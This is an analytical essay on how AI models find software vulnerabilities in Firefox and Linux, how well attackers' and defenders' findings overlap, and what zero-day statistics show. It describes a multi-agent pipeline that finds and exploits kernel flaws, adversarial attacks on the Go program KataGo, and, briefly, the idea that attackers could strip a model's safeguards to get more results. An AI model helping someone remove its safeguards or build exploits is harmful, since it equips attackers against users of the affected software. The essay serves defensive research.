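The rise from 42 fixes in June to 167 in October also doesn't mean that discoveries quadrupled, because Mozilla changed how it counts flaws. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla used to group the memory errors its own staff found under a single CVE and now gives each error its own. If outsiders reported 40 flaws and Mozilla's staff found 100 memory errors, the old practice would produce 41 entries and the new one 140. On the other hand, Mozilla has released new versions more often since September. Five came out in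 the ten weeks before October 27, so the 167 fixes represent about two weeks of work, whereas a release in early summer represented a month or more.

### How much did Mythos Preview leave behind?

The later finds in Firefox allow a rough check on Chauvin's estimate that Mythos Preview and earlier tools had found 70% to 80% of severe flaws. If a search finds F flaws, and these are a share s of the total, then:

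*flaws left = F × (1 − s) ÷ s*

With 271 flaws found, this gives 116 left if the share was 70%, 90 if it was 75%, and 68 if it was 80%. The two searches counted different things, so the 81 flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found don't confirm this estimate, even though 81 is within the range.

All 81 flaws were high-severity, while the 271 presumably included milder ones. About 65% of flaws were high-severity both in February (14 of 22) and in Firefox 159 (108 of 167). If the same was true in April, Mythos Preview found about 175 high-severity flaws, and Chauvin's estimate would leave another 44 to 75, slightly fewer than the 81.

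Some of the 81 may have been in code written after April, and those don't count against the estimate. If new high-severity flaws enter Firefox about as fast as Mozilla fixed them in 2025, six months would add about 35. That would leave about 46 old flaws among the 81, which is again consistent with the estimate.

However, others besides GPT-6 Cyber also searched after April. Firefox 159 alone fixed 108 high-severity flaws. If 35 of those were new, the other 73 already existed in April, so the April search had found at most 175 of 248 flaws, or 71%. Every other old flaw fixed in the intervening releases, or found in future, lowers that share. Another 75 would reduce it to 54%.

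Chauvin's estimate may still be right about all the flaws found by the time Mozilla finished using Mythos Preview. The 271 flaws came from an initial evaluation, and Mozilla kept using AI models afterwards, so Mythos Preview may have found some of the later flaws too. His estimate also includes flaws that fuzzers and earlier models had already found. For the April search alone, it looks somewhat too high, and half to two thirds seems more likely.

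Nobody seems to have used Firefox's public code history to work out when each of its 2026 flaws entered the code, as Ozment and Schechter did for OpenBSD. Doing so could settle the question by showing how many of the 81 were already present when Mythos Preview searched.

Chauvin's bolder conclusion was that no later model would find as many old flaws in the same code. That has held so far in Firefox, where the later count of 81 flaws is far below the earlier 271.

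### Linux

The conclusion looks much weaker for Linux. In June, the Washington Post reported that Mythos had discovered 479 vulnerabilities in the kernel. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described a single run of its cyber model that reproduced 1,724 kernel vulnerabilities. These included 948 confirmed *local privilege escalation* flaws, which let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a machine. The model also wrote patches for those 948 flaws.

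People were already discussing a third of the flaws in public, according to Fadilpašić (2026) in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. If that fraction applies to the 948, about 316 were known and 632 were not.

These figures give another estimate of how much earlier searchers had missed. Suppose developers had already fixed all 479 flaws that Mythos found, so OpenAI's model could not find them again. Earlier searchers would then have found 479 + 316 = 795 of 1,427 flaws, or 56%. The true share is probably lower, because some of the 479 would not have given an attacker full control and because OpenAI's run is unlikely to have found everything. For the share to reach 70%, about 290 of the 632 unknown flaws would have to be in code that programmers wrote after Mythos searched the kernel.

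Chauvin's estimate might still be right for the parts of the kernel that Mythos examined closely. But the kernel is huge, and Mythos may have skipped much of it. If so, the estimate offers defenders little comfort, because attackers can search the parts Mythos skipped.

OpenAI's search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each flaw that gave full control. This average also gives no evidence of the steeply rising cost per flaw that Böhme and Falk saw with fuzzers, but it doesn't rule out such a rise. If the last hundred flaws accounted for half the cost, they would have cost $6,000 each and the others about $700. A graph of flaws found against money spent would be more informative than the total.

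### The same method with a better model

The closest thing to a fair comparison between models comes from OpenAI's own tests. With the same surrounding software, GPT-6 Cyber produced working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, almost six times as many as the 166 that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited.

Some of this improvement is in writing exploits rather than in finding flaws. A weaker model may notice a defect but fail to turn it into an attack. On ExploitGym, a test that gives models a vulnerability to exploit, GPT-6 Cyber succeeded 48.5% of the time and the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%, according to Bot Mutiny.

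A model's results also depend on whether it refuses the work. GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, whereas OpenAI tuned GPT-6 Cyber for security work. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) describes a test based on vulnerabilities in three widely used server programs. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, and the general model GPT-6 Astra refused all of them. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 166 exploits, so it didn't refuse everything, but it may have refused some tasks. If so, an attacker who removes a model's safeguards could find more flaws without a more capable model.

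### The same models with a better method

Researchers at Arizona State University instead kept to older models and improved the method. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* summarizes the results, which Yan Shoshitaishvili presented at the security conference in August. The team, which included undergraduates, searched the Linux kernel with earlier GPT models and found about 300 flaws. Mythos had found 479, and the team attributed the difference to the workflows around Mythos. They built similar workflows around three GPT models and found about 600. After they trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, the total rose to about 1,000.

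Older models had therefore found twice as many flaws as a newer one reportedly had. The comparison is loose, because the two groups may have counted differently and spent different amounts. The team also found flaws faster than it could write detailed reports and propose fixes, so kernel developers presumably had not confirmed all 1,000. But the increase from 300 to 600 is harder to dismiss, because the same team was searching the same kernel.

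Organization makes so much difference because a model that can recognize a flaw often fails to do so. Suppose it has a 2% chance of noticing a certain flaw each time it reads the right file. It will almost certainly miss the flaw in one reading, but in a hundred independent readings it has an 87% chance of catching it. A hundred readings also produce about a hundred times as many false alarms, so the extra readings are useless if people have to check each alarm, but take only computing time if machines can do the checking.

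OpenAI's system divides the work along these lines, as Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, describes:

1. Scout agents go through millions of lines of code and choose promising places to look.
2. Analyst agents read those places closely and flag suspicious logic.
3. Triage agents start a virtual machine and try to trigger each suspected flaw, which removes false alarms.
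4. Exploit agents try to use the flaws that remain against the kernel's modern defenses, and draft patches for people to review.

The scouts help because a model that searches the whole kernel evenly will mostly examine code that has no flaws. The triage agents help by letting the analysts report weak suspicions that a human team would tell them to ignore.

So defenders can't assume that the threat stays the same between model releases. Someone who organizes the search better can use last year's model to find flaws that its makers never found with it. A better workflow can also make up some of the difference for a defender who can't get the newest model.

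### Programs in which strong models found little

Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, which suggests that stronger searchers don't always find many more flaws. V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, may be a similar case. In August, OpenAI reported that it had studied V8 extensively with GPT-5.6-Cyber and found two unknown vulnerabilities, which an attacker could combine to break out of a barrier that limits the damage from memory errors. That is far fewer than the hundreds found in Firefox, although OpenAI may have described only its most striking finds.

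OpenBSD, where Mythos Preview had several dozen findings, falls in between. The Hacker News (2026) reports that by June, OpenAI's program for supplying cyber models to defenders had found a 23-year-old use-after-free in the part of OpenBSD that lets programs coordinate with each other. New code can't explain that find, because the flaw was there during all of Anthropic's thousand runs, which apparently missed it. Use-after-frees are also among the types of flaw that Chauvin expected to be hard to find by reading code.

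Size probably explains much of the difference. curl is tiny compared with Linux, so a few thorough searches can cover all of it several times. Using different tools also helps, because each one that had scanned curl was likely to miss different things. If this is right, defenders could realistically find all the flaws that current models can detect in a small library, but would need far more searching to do the same in a kernel. This is encouraging for small shared components such as Log4j, if somebody pays for the search.

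### An experiment with the game of Go

With real software, the code, the models and the budgets all change at once, so researchers have had more control when studying programs that play the board game Go. One such program, KataGo, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. This attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even though human amateurs could beat the attacker. It usually won by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounding the ring, a danger KataGo did not detect until it was too late.

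Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tried to fix the weakness in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). They tested three defenses, and trained a fresh attacker against each one:

| Defense | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Train KataGo on hand-made examples of the trap | 91% |
| Train KataGo against an attacker, train a new attacker against the result, and repeat for nine rounds | 81% |
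| Train a new Go program with a different type of neural network | 78% |

Some of the defended programs did well against the attackers they had trained on, but none withstood the new ones, as pessimists about software would predict. A defender who had tested these programs only against known attacks would have thought them much safer than they were.

However, most of the reliable new attacks were further versions of the same trick with the ring. The trick had a great many versions, and training against some left others open. This fits Gaynor's argument for removing a whole class of flaw rather than fixing examples of it, except that nobody knew how to remove this class.

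The experiment is a better guide to the security of AI systems than to that of Firefox or Linux, because flaws in software can be fixed more reliably. When a programmer adds a missing check to a browser, that particular flaw is gone. Further training makes a neural network less likely to repeat a mistake, but it doesn't guarantee anything about positions that differ from the ones in training, and it may introduce new mistakes. A compiler also can't reject a bad move the way it can reject some faulty code.

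### What the additional flaws are

The number of flaws found can rise because people are searching code nobody had searched before, getting better at finding familiar kinds of flaw, or finding new kinds. Each explanation implies quite a different future.

Searching code for the first time turns up many flaws, but that gain happens only once. Chauvin used this to explain part of Mythos Preview's total, and it may also explain some of the rise in Microsoft's monthly updates, from 169 CVEs in April to 622 in July. Tony Anscombe suggests in WeLiveSecurity that AI could eventually finish searching the world's existing software, after which only better models would find more flaws in it. He admits that this may be wishful thinking.

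This can't be the whole explanation for Firefox, where skilled people and fuzzers had searched for years. Better search for familiar kinds of flaw seems to explain most of what happened there. The advisories from June to August list use-after-free flaws, mistakes about where a piece of memory ends, and escapes from the sandbox, all of which security researchers have known about for decades. The Arizona State result also supports this, since training on known vulnerabilities raised the team's total by two thirds, which would be surprising if the remaining flaws were unlike the old ones.

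If most of the flaws being found are of familiar kinds, the number found should eventually fall in any program that many good searchers have covered, though it may rise first, as it did in Linux. If one model finds 5% of the flaws of some type and its successor finds 50% of the rest, the successor's total will be about ten times as large. The next model can find at most as many as the successor did, because only half are left. Rising totals are therefore poor evidence that the supply of flaws is endless.

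No model has yet clearly discovered a new kind of flaw in these programs. GPT-6 Cyber came closest. It used at least ten previously unknown techniques to take control of Linux machines, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). But these were new ways of exploiting flaws, and the flaws themselves may have been ordinary.

New techniques can still make old flaws more dangerous. Besides finding the 81 unknown flaws in Firefox, GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 issues Mozilla already knew about were more severe than anyone had reported. A searcher's skill therefore affects both how many bugs are found and how many known bugs count as high-leverage vulnerabilities. A team that fixes only the bugs it considers dangerous is relying on attackers being no better than its own tools at exploiting the rest.

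## Whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws

Attackers can buy or copy most of the search tools that defenders use, so better tools don't by themselves favor either side. What an attacker can use at any moment is:

*usable stock = flaws the attacker has found − those that defenders have also found and closed*

If both sides find the same flaws, defenders can eliminate this stock by searching their own code and fixing it quickly. But defenders can fix thousands of flaws and still leave the attacker with nearly all of its own if the two sides find different ones.

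### A million bugs

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) gives an example in which Paddy, a member of the Irish Republican Army, wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer, and Brian has to stop him. The computer runs a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year, while Brian, who has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of several governments, can test for 10 million.

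In Anderson's example, a system has a million bugs. Paddy, the attacker, has a one-in-a-million chance of finding any particular bug in a year, so he finds about one. Brian, the defender, has a 1% chance with each bug and finds about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that Paddy's is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 finds and a 10% chance, which don't follow from his inputs.) At this pace, Brian would need 69 years to have an even chance of finding that one bug, and Paddy would find dozens more in the meantime. Brian is losing even though he has searched 10,000 times as much as Paddy, because "different testers find different bugs".

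Anderson considered several things that might reduce Paddy's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred helpers or has to trade with other attackers, which slows him down but doesn't stop him. A new compiler might remove a whole type of memory error at once. Or engineers could make the part that security depends on small enough to search completely. Suppose that part is a thousandth of the program and contains 1,000 bugs, and that testers who concentrate on it find each bug 1,000 times as fast. Paddy still finds one bug a year, but Brian now has a 99.995% chance of having found it too. Anderson doubted that software makers would build such systems soon, because the systems make work harder for the outside developers the makers want to attract.

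Brian could also search much more, as AI now allows, but so could Paddy. If both multiply their effort by *s*, Paddy finds about *s* bugs, and Brian misses a share *e*^(−0.01*s*) of them:

*bugs that only Paddy has ≈ s × e^(−0.01s)*

| Effort on both sides, compared with the original | Bugs Paddy finds | Share of them that Brian misses | Bugs that only Paddy has |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1 | 99% | 1 |
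| 10× | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| 100× | 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 300× | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| 1,000× | 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.05 |

More searching helps Paddy until both sides search a hundred times as much as they did at first. After that it helps Brian, and by a thousand times he has practically won. When the attacker is much weaker than the defender, the height of the peak is roughly:

*number of bugs × (attacker's effort ÷ defender's effort) ÷ 2.7*

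Here the peak is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 ÷ 2.7, or 37. The time it takes to find a bug doesn't appear in this formula, so making bugs harder to find delays the peak, the worst moment for defenders, without lowering it. Having fewer bugs does lower it. If only 1% of the million are vulnerabilities, the peak is 0.37.

### When more searching favors defenders

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, describe the same pattern in several kinds of conflict. When both sides invest more, the attacker gains at first and the defender gains later. In their model of software, a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D:

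*flaws that only the attacker has = A × (N − D) ÷ N*

As in the earlier example of a program with 1,000 flaws, when the attacker and defender search equally well, the attacker gets the most usable flaws if each finds half. The formula also shows how much harder the attacker's job becomes as the defender finds more than half. In a program with ten flaws, the attacker has to find two to expect one usable flaw if the defender has found five, and all ten if the defender has found nine.

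The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are uncorrelated, that no new flaws enter during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none remain. The last assumption favors defenders, because random searchers increasingly rediscover flaws they already know. With proportional growth, Paddy's advantage would peak at 25 bugs, and Brian would find all one million at 100 times his original effort. With random search, he would still miss 37% of them at that level of effort. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that neither diminishing returns nor correlated discoveries change the basic pattern. They think automated search would decisively favor defenders if it let them find most of their flaws faster than new ones arrive.

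The switch happens only if defenders can eventually cover everything. An army with few troops leaves gaps in its border for an invader to exploit, but with enough troops it can close them all. If a ship instead fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, on average two missiles out of ten get through, and twenty out of a hundred. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defenders can cover software as troops cover a border if its flaws run out, but not if flaws are so plentiful that finding thousands hardly changes how many remain.

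### Harder flaws behind the easy ones

Anderson's bugs are all equally hard to find. Suppose the program also contains a million harder bugs that each take a thousand times as long to find, or a trillion hours. At first these hardly matter, because Paddy would need a thousand years to find one of them.

When both sides search with 900 times their original effort, Paddy has only about one bug that Brian lacks, and Brian seems to be winning. But both have begun to find the harder bugs, so further searching helps Paddy again. His advantage peaks a second time at 100,000 times the original effort, again at 37 bugs, because the height of the peak doesn't depend on how hard the bugs are to find. At a million times the original effort, his advantage is almost gone. If there are another million bugs that are a thousand times harder still, his advantage rises and falls again.

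The race therefore ends if the pool of flaws is fixed, but continues through an endless series of harder groups unless those groups shrink. If each group has a tenth as many bugs as the one before, the peaks are 37, 3.7 and 0.37, and defenders soon have little to worry about.

Brady's formula for testing, in which the failure rate falls only in inverse proportion to the amount of testing, implies that the groups don't shrink as bugs get harder to find. With a million bugs at every tenfold step in difficulty, the peaks merge. Once both sides search at least a hundred times as much as they did at first, Paddy has between about 38 and 48 bugs to himself, however much more they search. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Anderson used this formula to argue that publishing a program's source code helps attackers and defenders equally, since it makes bugs easier for both to find. The same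 argument applies to a search tool that both sides have.

But it applies only in the long run. Suppose testers have searched a program for 10,000 hours, and then a new tool makes each hour of searching worth a hundred of the old ones. An attacker's chance of finding something in the next hour rises about a hundredfold. By Brady's formula, the chance returns to its old level only after defenders search for another 9,900 hours with the new tool. Those hours may be cheap if machines do the work, but defenders who skip them are much worse off than before the tool existed.

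### How often two people found the same flaw

If all flaws are equally hard to find, the advantage switches to defenders once they have found about half of the flaws an attacker has found, or 63% if the attacker is far weaker. Researchers tried to measure this overlap long before AI could search for flaws. Ozment found that just under 8% of Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 credited more than one finder. He was replying to Rescorla, who had argued that attackers were unlikely to find the flaws that defenders found.

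For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) had something much closer to an attacker's stockpile. A private group of exploit developers, which they call BUSBY, let them study 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. Over the whole period, outsiders made about 40% of the underlying vulnerabilities public. They exposed 5.8% of the stockpile in a typical year and 0.9% in a typical 90 days. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years after the group found the vulnerability. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years.

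The usually quoted figure of 5.8% a year fits poorly with the lifetimes. Ablon and Bogart calculated the average lifetime of 6.9 years by assuming that exploits die at a constant rate, which would be about 13% a year. The lifetimes leave out exploits of uncertain status and those that stopped working when developers happened to rewrite the code, whereas the 5.8% figure keeps both in the stockpile. The 5.8% figure is also a median of yearly percentages that varied a lot. For an exploit that nobody has accidentally disabled, 13% is probably the better estimate of the yearly risk.

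Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, thought even that was too low. He told Motherboard, in *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, that exploits lasted closer to one year on average, and three at most. Different customers and targets might explain the difference. In the BUSBY data, the exploits that were bought from outsiders and later died had lasted about 1.4 years, but there were fewer than ten of them.

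Exploit developers also told Ablon and Bogart that code changes disabled more of their exploits than independent discovery did. This helps defenders because a rewrite can remove an attacker's flaw that no one else has found. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the study measured how often flaws became public. People who worry about secret stockpiles are more concerned that a rival spy agency will find the same flaw, which it would not announce.

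Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used public and internal bug records instead. They looked at serious flaws in four programs and counted those that at least two parties had reported independently:

| Program | Serious flaws | Flaws with a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
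| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures are corrected. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged in *What You See Is What You Get* that an earlier version had counted duplicates generated by Google's automatic testing system itself. The corrections lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

The true rates are probably higher. Few people report a flaw after a patch is public, so the count covers only the time between the first report and the patch, which at OpenSSL could be as short as a week. The records were also incomplete. Two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other, but the project recorded only one of them. Finally, the data exclude anyone who found a flaw and didn't report it, such as an attacker who kept one of the other 2,339 secret.

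But the average rate of rediscovery may be too high for the flaws that matter most. Bugcrowd, which runs programs that pay people to report flaws, told Herr and colleagues that a second person found 16.9% of the most severe flaws reported through its programs, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

The same data suggest that some flaws are much easier to find than others. In Chrome, where 10.8% of flaws were rediscovered, about 20% of the rediscovered flaws had two or more extra finders. If all flaws were equally easy to find, that figure would have been about 6%. In Firefox and Android it was about 30%, compared with an expected 7% and 12%. Some of the excess may come from people who submitted one flaw under several names, or who heard that others were finding flaws in a certain place. But if much of the excess is real, many people find the easy flaws and very few find the hard ones,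 so a skilled attacker's best flaws are less likely to be rediscovered than the average of 12.7% implies. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the chance of rediscovery to measure how hard each flaw in Chromium and Firefox was to find, and concludes that finding and patching flaws does make it harder for attackers to find vulnerabilities.

A program's age might matter too. In 2015, Moussouris and Siegel's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* presented a Facebook-funded simulation of the zero-day market. According to Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools*, the simulation gave a 9% overlap between attackers and defenders for young software and 0.8% for mature software. This makes sense if the first people to search a new program all find its obvious flaws, and later searchers look for rarer ones that few others notice. But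 both numbers come from a model, and Herr and colleagues noted that no formal paper had described its methods or data. OpenSSL, which was old and had the lowest measured rate, fits the pattern, though two duplicates are very weak evidence.

All these yearly or shorter-term rates are far below one half. If they are roughly right, better tools for both sides would have helped attackers at the time.

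### When both sides use the same model

The people in these studies had different tools, skills and habits. Attackers and defenders who run the same AI model should find more of the same flaws, as Chauvin expects, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis shows that this overlap favors the defender.

Attackers and defenders can find many more of the same flaws when some flaws are easier to find than others. In the earlier program with 100 easy flaws and 900 hard ones, an attacker and a defender who each find 98 flaws have about 64 in common, so the attacker has about 34 that the defender lacks. If all 1,000 flaws were equally easy to find and each side still found 98, they would have only about 10 in common, and the attacker would have about 88 that the defender lacks. Sharing a model increases the overlap in this way if the same flaws are easy for everyone who uses it.

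Defenders who use the same model as attackers but have a much smaller budget will still miss many of the flaws that attackers find. A model often overlooks a flaw that it can recognize, so a defender who has it read a file once may miss what an attacker found by having it read the file a hundred times.

Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that attackers and defenders now find enough of the same flaws that software projects should change how they treat vulnerability reports. When he led the security team for the Go programming language, he taught new members that reports deserved a prompt reply and public credit, because researchers were offering rare insight and keeping it secret until a fix was ready. He now thinks that models are as good as almost any researcher, and that maintainers and attackers can both run them. Attackers may not need to read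 a report if their own model can find the flaw.

William Woodruff, who sorts through well over a dozen reports a week, replied that he can ban anyone who sends a sloppy report and wait for a better report of the same flaw from somebody else's model. That works only if different people's models often find the same flaws. However, Woodruff was talking about bugs that are "shallow" to models, and neither he nor Valsorda says how many reports are duplicates.

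People had publicly discussed about a third of the 948 Linux flaws before OpenAI's model reproduced them. The April search of Firefox with Mythos Preview probably found half to two thirds of the serious flaws then present. These figures compare defenders who used different models, and they aren't yearly rates, so they don't measure the same thing as the older studies' 5.8% and 12.7%. But they are far higher, and they are near the point at which more searching begins to favor defenders. Large, well-searched programs may now be close to the peak of the attackers' advantage, if no large group of harder flaws comes next.

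Secrecy is also still useful when the overlap is two thirds. If a project published 90 unfixed flaws and attackers already had 60 of them, it would give them the other 30. Valsorda agrees that some reports still need special treatment, including those about extremely severe flaws.

### Searching where defenders don't

An attacker can try to find flaws that defenders miss by searching different code. In his paper on open and closed systems, Anderson points out that attackers can concentrate on one part of a system while defenders have to protect all of it. For example, volunteers might pay little attention to the code that connects Linux to smartcard readers, and a hostile government could study it closely. He also gives the counterargument that if bugs are scattered at random, no part of a program is a better place to look than any other.

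That is true of the number of flaws an attacker finds, but not of the number that defenders have missed. Suppose defenders have found 90% of the flaws in one half of a program and 10% in the other. If an attacker finds 100 flaws spread evenly over both halves, defenders will have missed 50 of them. If all 100 are in the neglected half, defenders will have missed 90. If defenders had instead found 50% of the flaws in each half, they would have missed 50 of the attacker's 100 wherever it searched.

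Defenders search software very unevenly, which helps attackers. Firefox and Linux get the newest models and large budgets, while many small libraries get neither. An attacker who moves to less popular software usually reaches fewer machines, unless the target is a neglected component inside many popular programs, as Log4j was. Defenders therefore need to search widely shared components about as thoroughly as the programs that contain them.

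Attackers can also look for flaws that nobody will close. Ablon and Bogart call vulnerabilities "immortal" when they are in products that their makers no longer maintain. It doesn't matter whether defenders find these too, because they can't get a patch.

Even in well-searched code, an attacker can predict what defenders will find by running the same public model on the program. The attacker assumes that defenders will soon fix every flaw the model reports, and saves flaws it misses, which might be found by human experts, a better workflow or a specially trained model. The attacker's and defenders' findings might then overlap by 80% on average, but hardly at all among the flaws the attacker saves. Predicting what defenders will find is harder when they have a model that attackers can't run, which is one advantage of giving new models to defenders first.

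Ablon and Bogart suggested that overlap among human searchers was low partly because private exploit developers looked for different flaws from public researchers and used different techniques. Moussouris told Threatpost that defenders benefit most from finding the flaws already in attackers' stockpiles, and that better search tools find them more efficiently than paying for individual flaws does. During Moussouris's time at Microsoft, if a hacker reported a large batch of flaws, the company would ask whether a new tool had found them and offer to pay to see it. Microsoft's engineers could then improve their own testing and find flaws that other users of the same technique had never reported.

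## What the record of zero-day attacks shows

Attackers keep their stockpiles secret, but every detected zero-day attack reveals a flaw that attackers had found and defenders had not yet closed. If defenders were finding nearly all the flaws in important software, such attacks should eventually become rare, but so far they haven't.

### Sixty to a hundred a year

Google's threat analysts count the zero-days they know attackers used each year. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025. The yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 for about five years, which is higher than before 2021. These totals tend to rise as analysts learn of past attacks. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives Google's earlier figures of 98 for 2023 and 75 for 2024.

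*AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Google counted an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month from January to August 2026. That is a rise of more than a third, though Mascellino calls it marginal. Much of the rise came in August, which had 22 zero-days, and without that month the 2026 average is between 9 and 10. August's count could be chance, especially since a single attack may use several flaws, or it could be the start of the difficult transition that Chauvin expects.

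Attackers also exploit flaws that are already public, and their use of these grew faster than their use of zero-days. The total number of exploited vulnerabilities rose from 10.5 to 18 a month. Zero-days account for 3 of the extra 7.5, and flaws first exploited after disclosure account for the other 4.5. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and announcements into exploits. If so, most of the increase comes from slow patching rather than from a larger supply of undisclosed flaws.

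*The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports a more worrying figure from the same data. Of the vulnerabilities that Google rates high-risk, attackers exploited 28 in all of 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026. The monthly rate for these flaws, which matter most here, therefore quadrupled, though these counts too include both zero-days and flaws that were already public.

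### Where the attackers went

The total has held steady, but the targets have changed a lot. Browsers dominated in 2021 and 2022 but accounted for less than 10% of zero-days in 2025. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser hardening is working. Attackers who escaped a browser's sandbox in 2025 went through the operating system or the graphics hardware instead of breaking the sandbox itself. But Charrier and colleagues also think attackers have become better at hiding, so some browser attacks may be missing from the count.

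Products sold mainly to organizations accounted for 37% of zero-days in 2023, 46% in 2024 and 48% in 2025. About half of the 43 such flaws in 2025 were in security and networking products, such as the devices that guard the edge of a company's network. Many of these products failed to check their input or to verify what a user was allowed to do, basic mistakes that developers know how to prevent. Most of these edge devices can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders, so attacks on them are probably undercounted.

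Twenty vendors had exactly one zero-day each in 2025. This fits Graham's view that flaws are sparse and code is endless. It also means a falling count for browsers can't show that attackers are running out of flaws in general, since they can move to other products.

Attackers may also be expanding their supply of zero-days by stealing source code. In one 2025 campaign, hackers linked to China broke into technology companies and took intellectual property that may have included source code. With the source code of a closed product, they could search for vulnerabilities about as well as the product's maker can.

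### What a steady count can mean

Roughly:

*zero-days counted = flaws attackers hold × share they use × share of those that someone detects in use*

Suppose attackers hold 10,000 flaws and use 2% of them in a year, and defenders detect 45% of those used. The year's count of detected zero-days is 90. At the same detection rate, the count is also 90 if attackers hold only 250 flaws but use 80% of them. An attacker who has one good way into a system has little reason to use a second, since every use risks exposing the flaw. The count therefore depends mostly on how often attackers need a replacement, rather than on how many flaws they hold.

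Better defense can raise the number of zero-days counted. Several attacks on phones in 2025 chained three or more flaws to get past newer protections, and researchers uncovered more of these chains in full than they used to. If attackers go from 20 attacks with two flaws each to 15 with four each, the number of attacks falls by a quarter while the number of zero-days rises from 40 to 60.

Exploit prices could help distinguish a large supply from a small one, because scarcity would raise prices well before it reduced the number of attacks. Suppose buyers need 100 exploits a year. If sellers can offer 1,000, competition keeps the price low. If they can offer only 110, the price may rise tenfold, but buyers who can afford it still get their 100. The number of attacks doesn't fall until the supply drops below what buyers need or the price exceeds what the attack is worth to them.

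The evidence on prices is thin. In a 2017 column for USENIX, Geer and the cryptographer Jon Callas quote the RAND study's conclusion that most of an exploit's cost comes from its value and "the lack of supply" rather than from labor. According to the same passage, a serious attacker can always get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. This suggests that in 2017 flaws were scarce enough to command a high price, but anyone with money could still get them. Graham's 2016 figure of $1 million for an iPhone flaw is consistent with this.

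If labor is a small part of the price of an exploit, AI that saves labor will not make exploits much cheaper unless it also increases the supply. Defenders who use AI reduce the supply by fixing flaws that sellers hold, so the price could rise or fall.

Even a good series of prices would be hard to interpret. The prices brokers advertise can differ from what they pay, and a seller may sell one exploit to several buyers. New protections make exploits harder to write even if flaws are as common as before. Demand also changes. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* says that Google could attribute 42 of the 90 zero-days of 2025, 18 of which definitely or probably involved commercial spyware vendors. For the first time, these companies accounted for more zero-days than traditional government espionage groups. They sell to governments that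 couldn't find flaws themselves, which brings new money into the market and would raise prices even if supply had not changed.

### Project Glasswing

A better test would give some defenders a much stronger search tool and see whether attacks on their products fell. Anthropic did roughly this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave some defenders early access to Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studies 13 participants: the twelve launch partners (including Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic itself) and IBM, which joined in May.

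Mosk's main comparison is with 267 Chinese firms. Anthropic had already barred companies controlled from China or Russia from all its models, so these firms could not join at any stage. Adding nine Russian firms makes almost no difference, because they published only ten vulnerabilities in the period. The comparison covers the six months before and after the launch and works like this:

*effect = (Glasswing firms' disclosures after ÷ before) ÷ (Chinese firms' disclosures after ÷ before)*

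If Glasswing firms tripled their disclosures while Chinese firms raised theirs by half, the effect would be a doubling. Mosk estimates a factor of 2.2, or about 36 additional vulnerabilities per firm per month. High-impact vulnerabilities rose to about two and a half times their expected level. Published flaws found by the Glasswing firms' own teams rose from about 4 per firm per month before the launch to 32 afterwards. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not just clearing out old reports.

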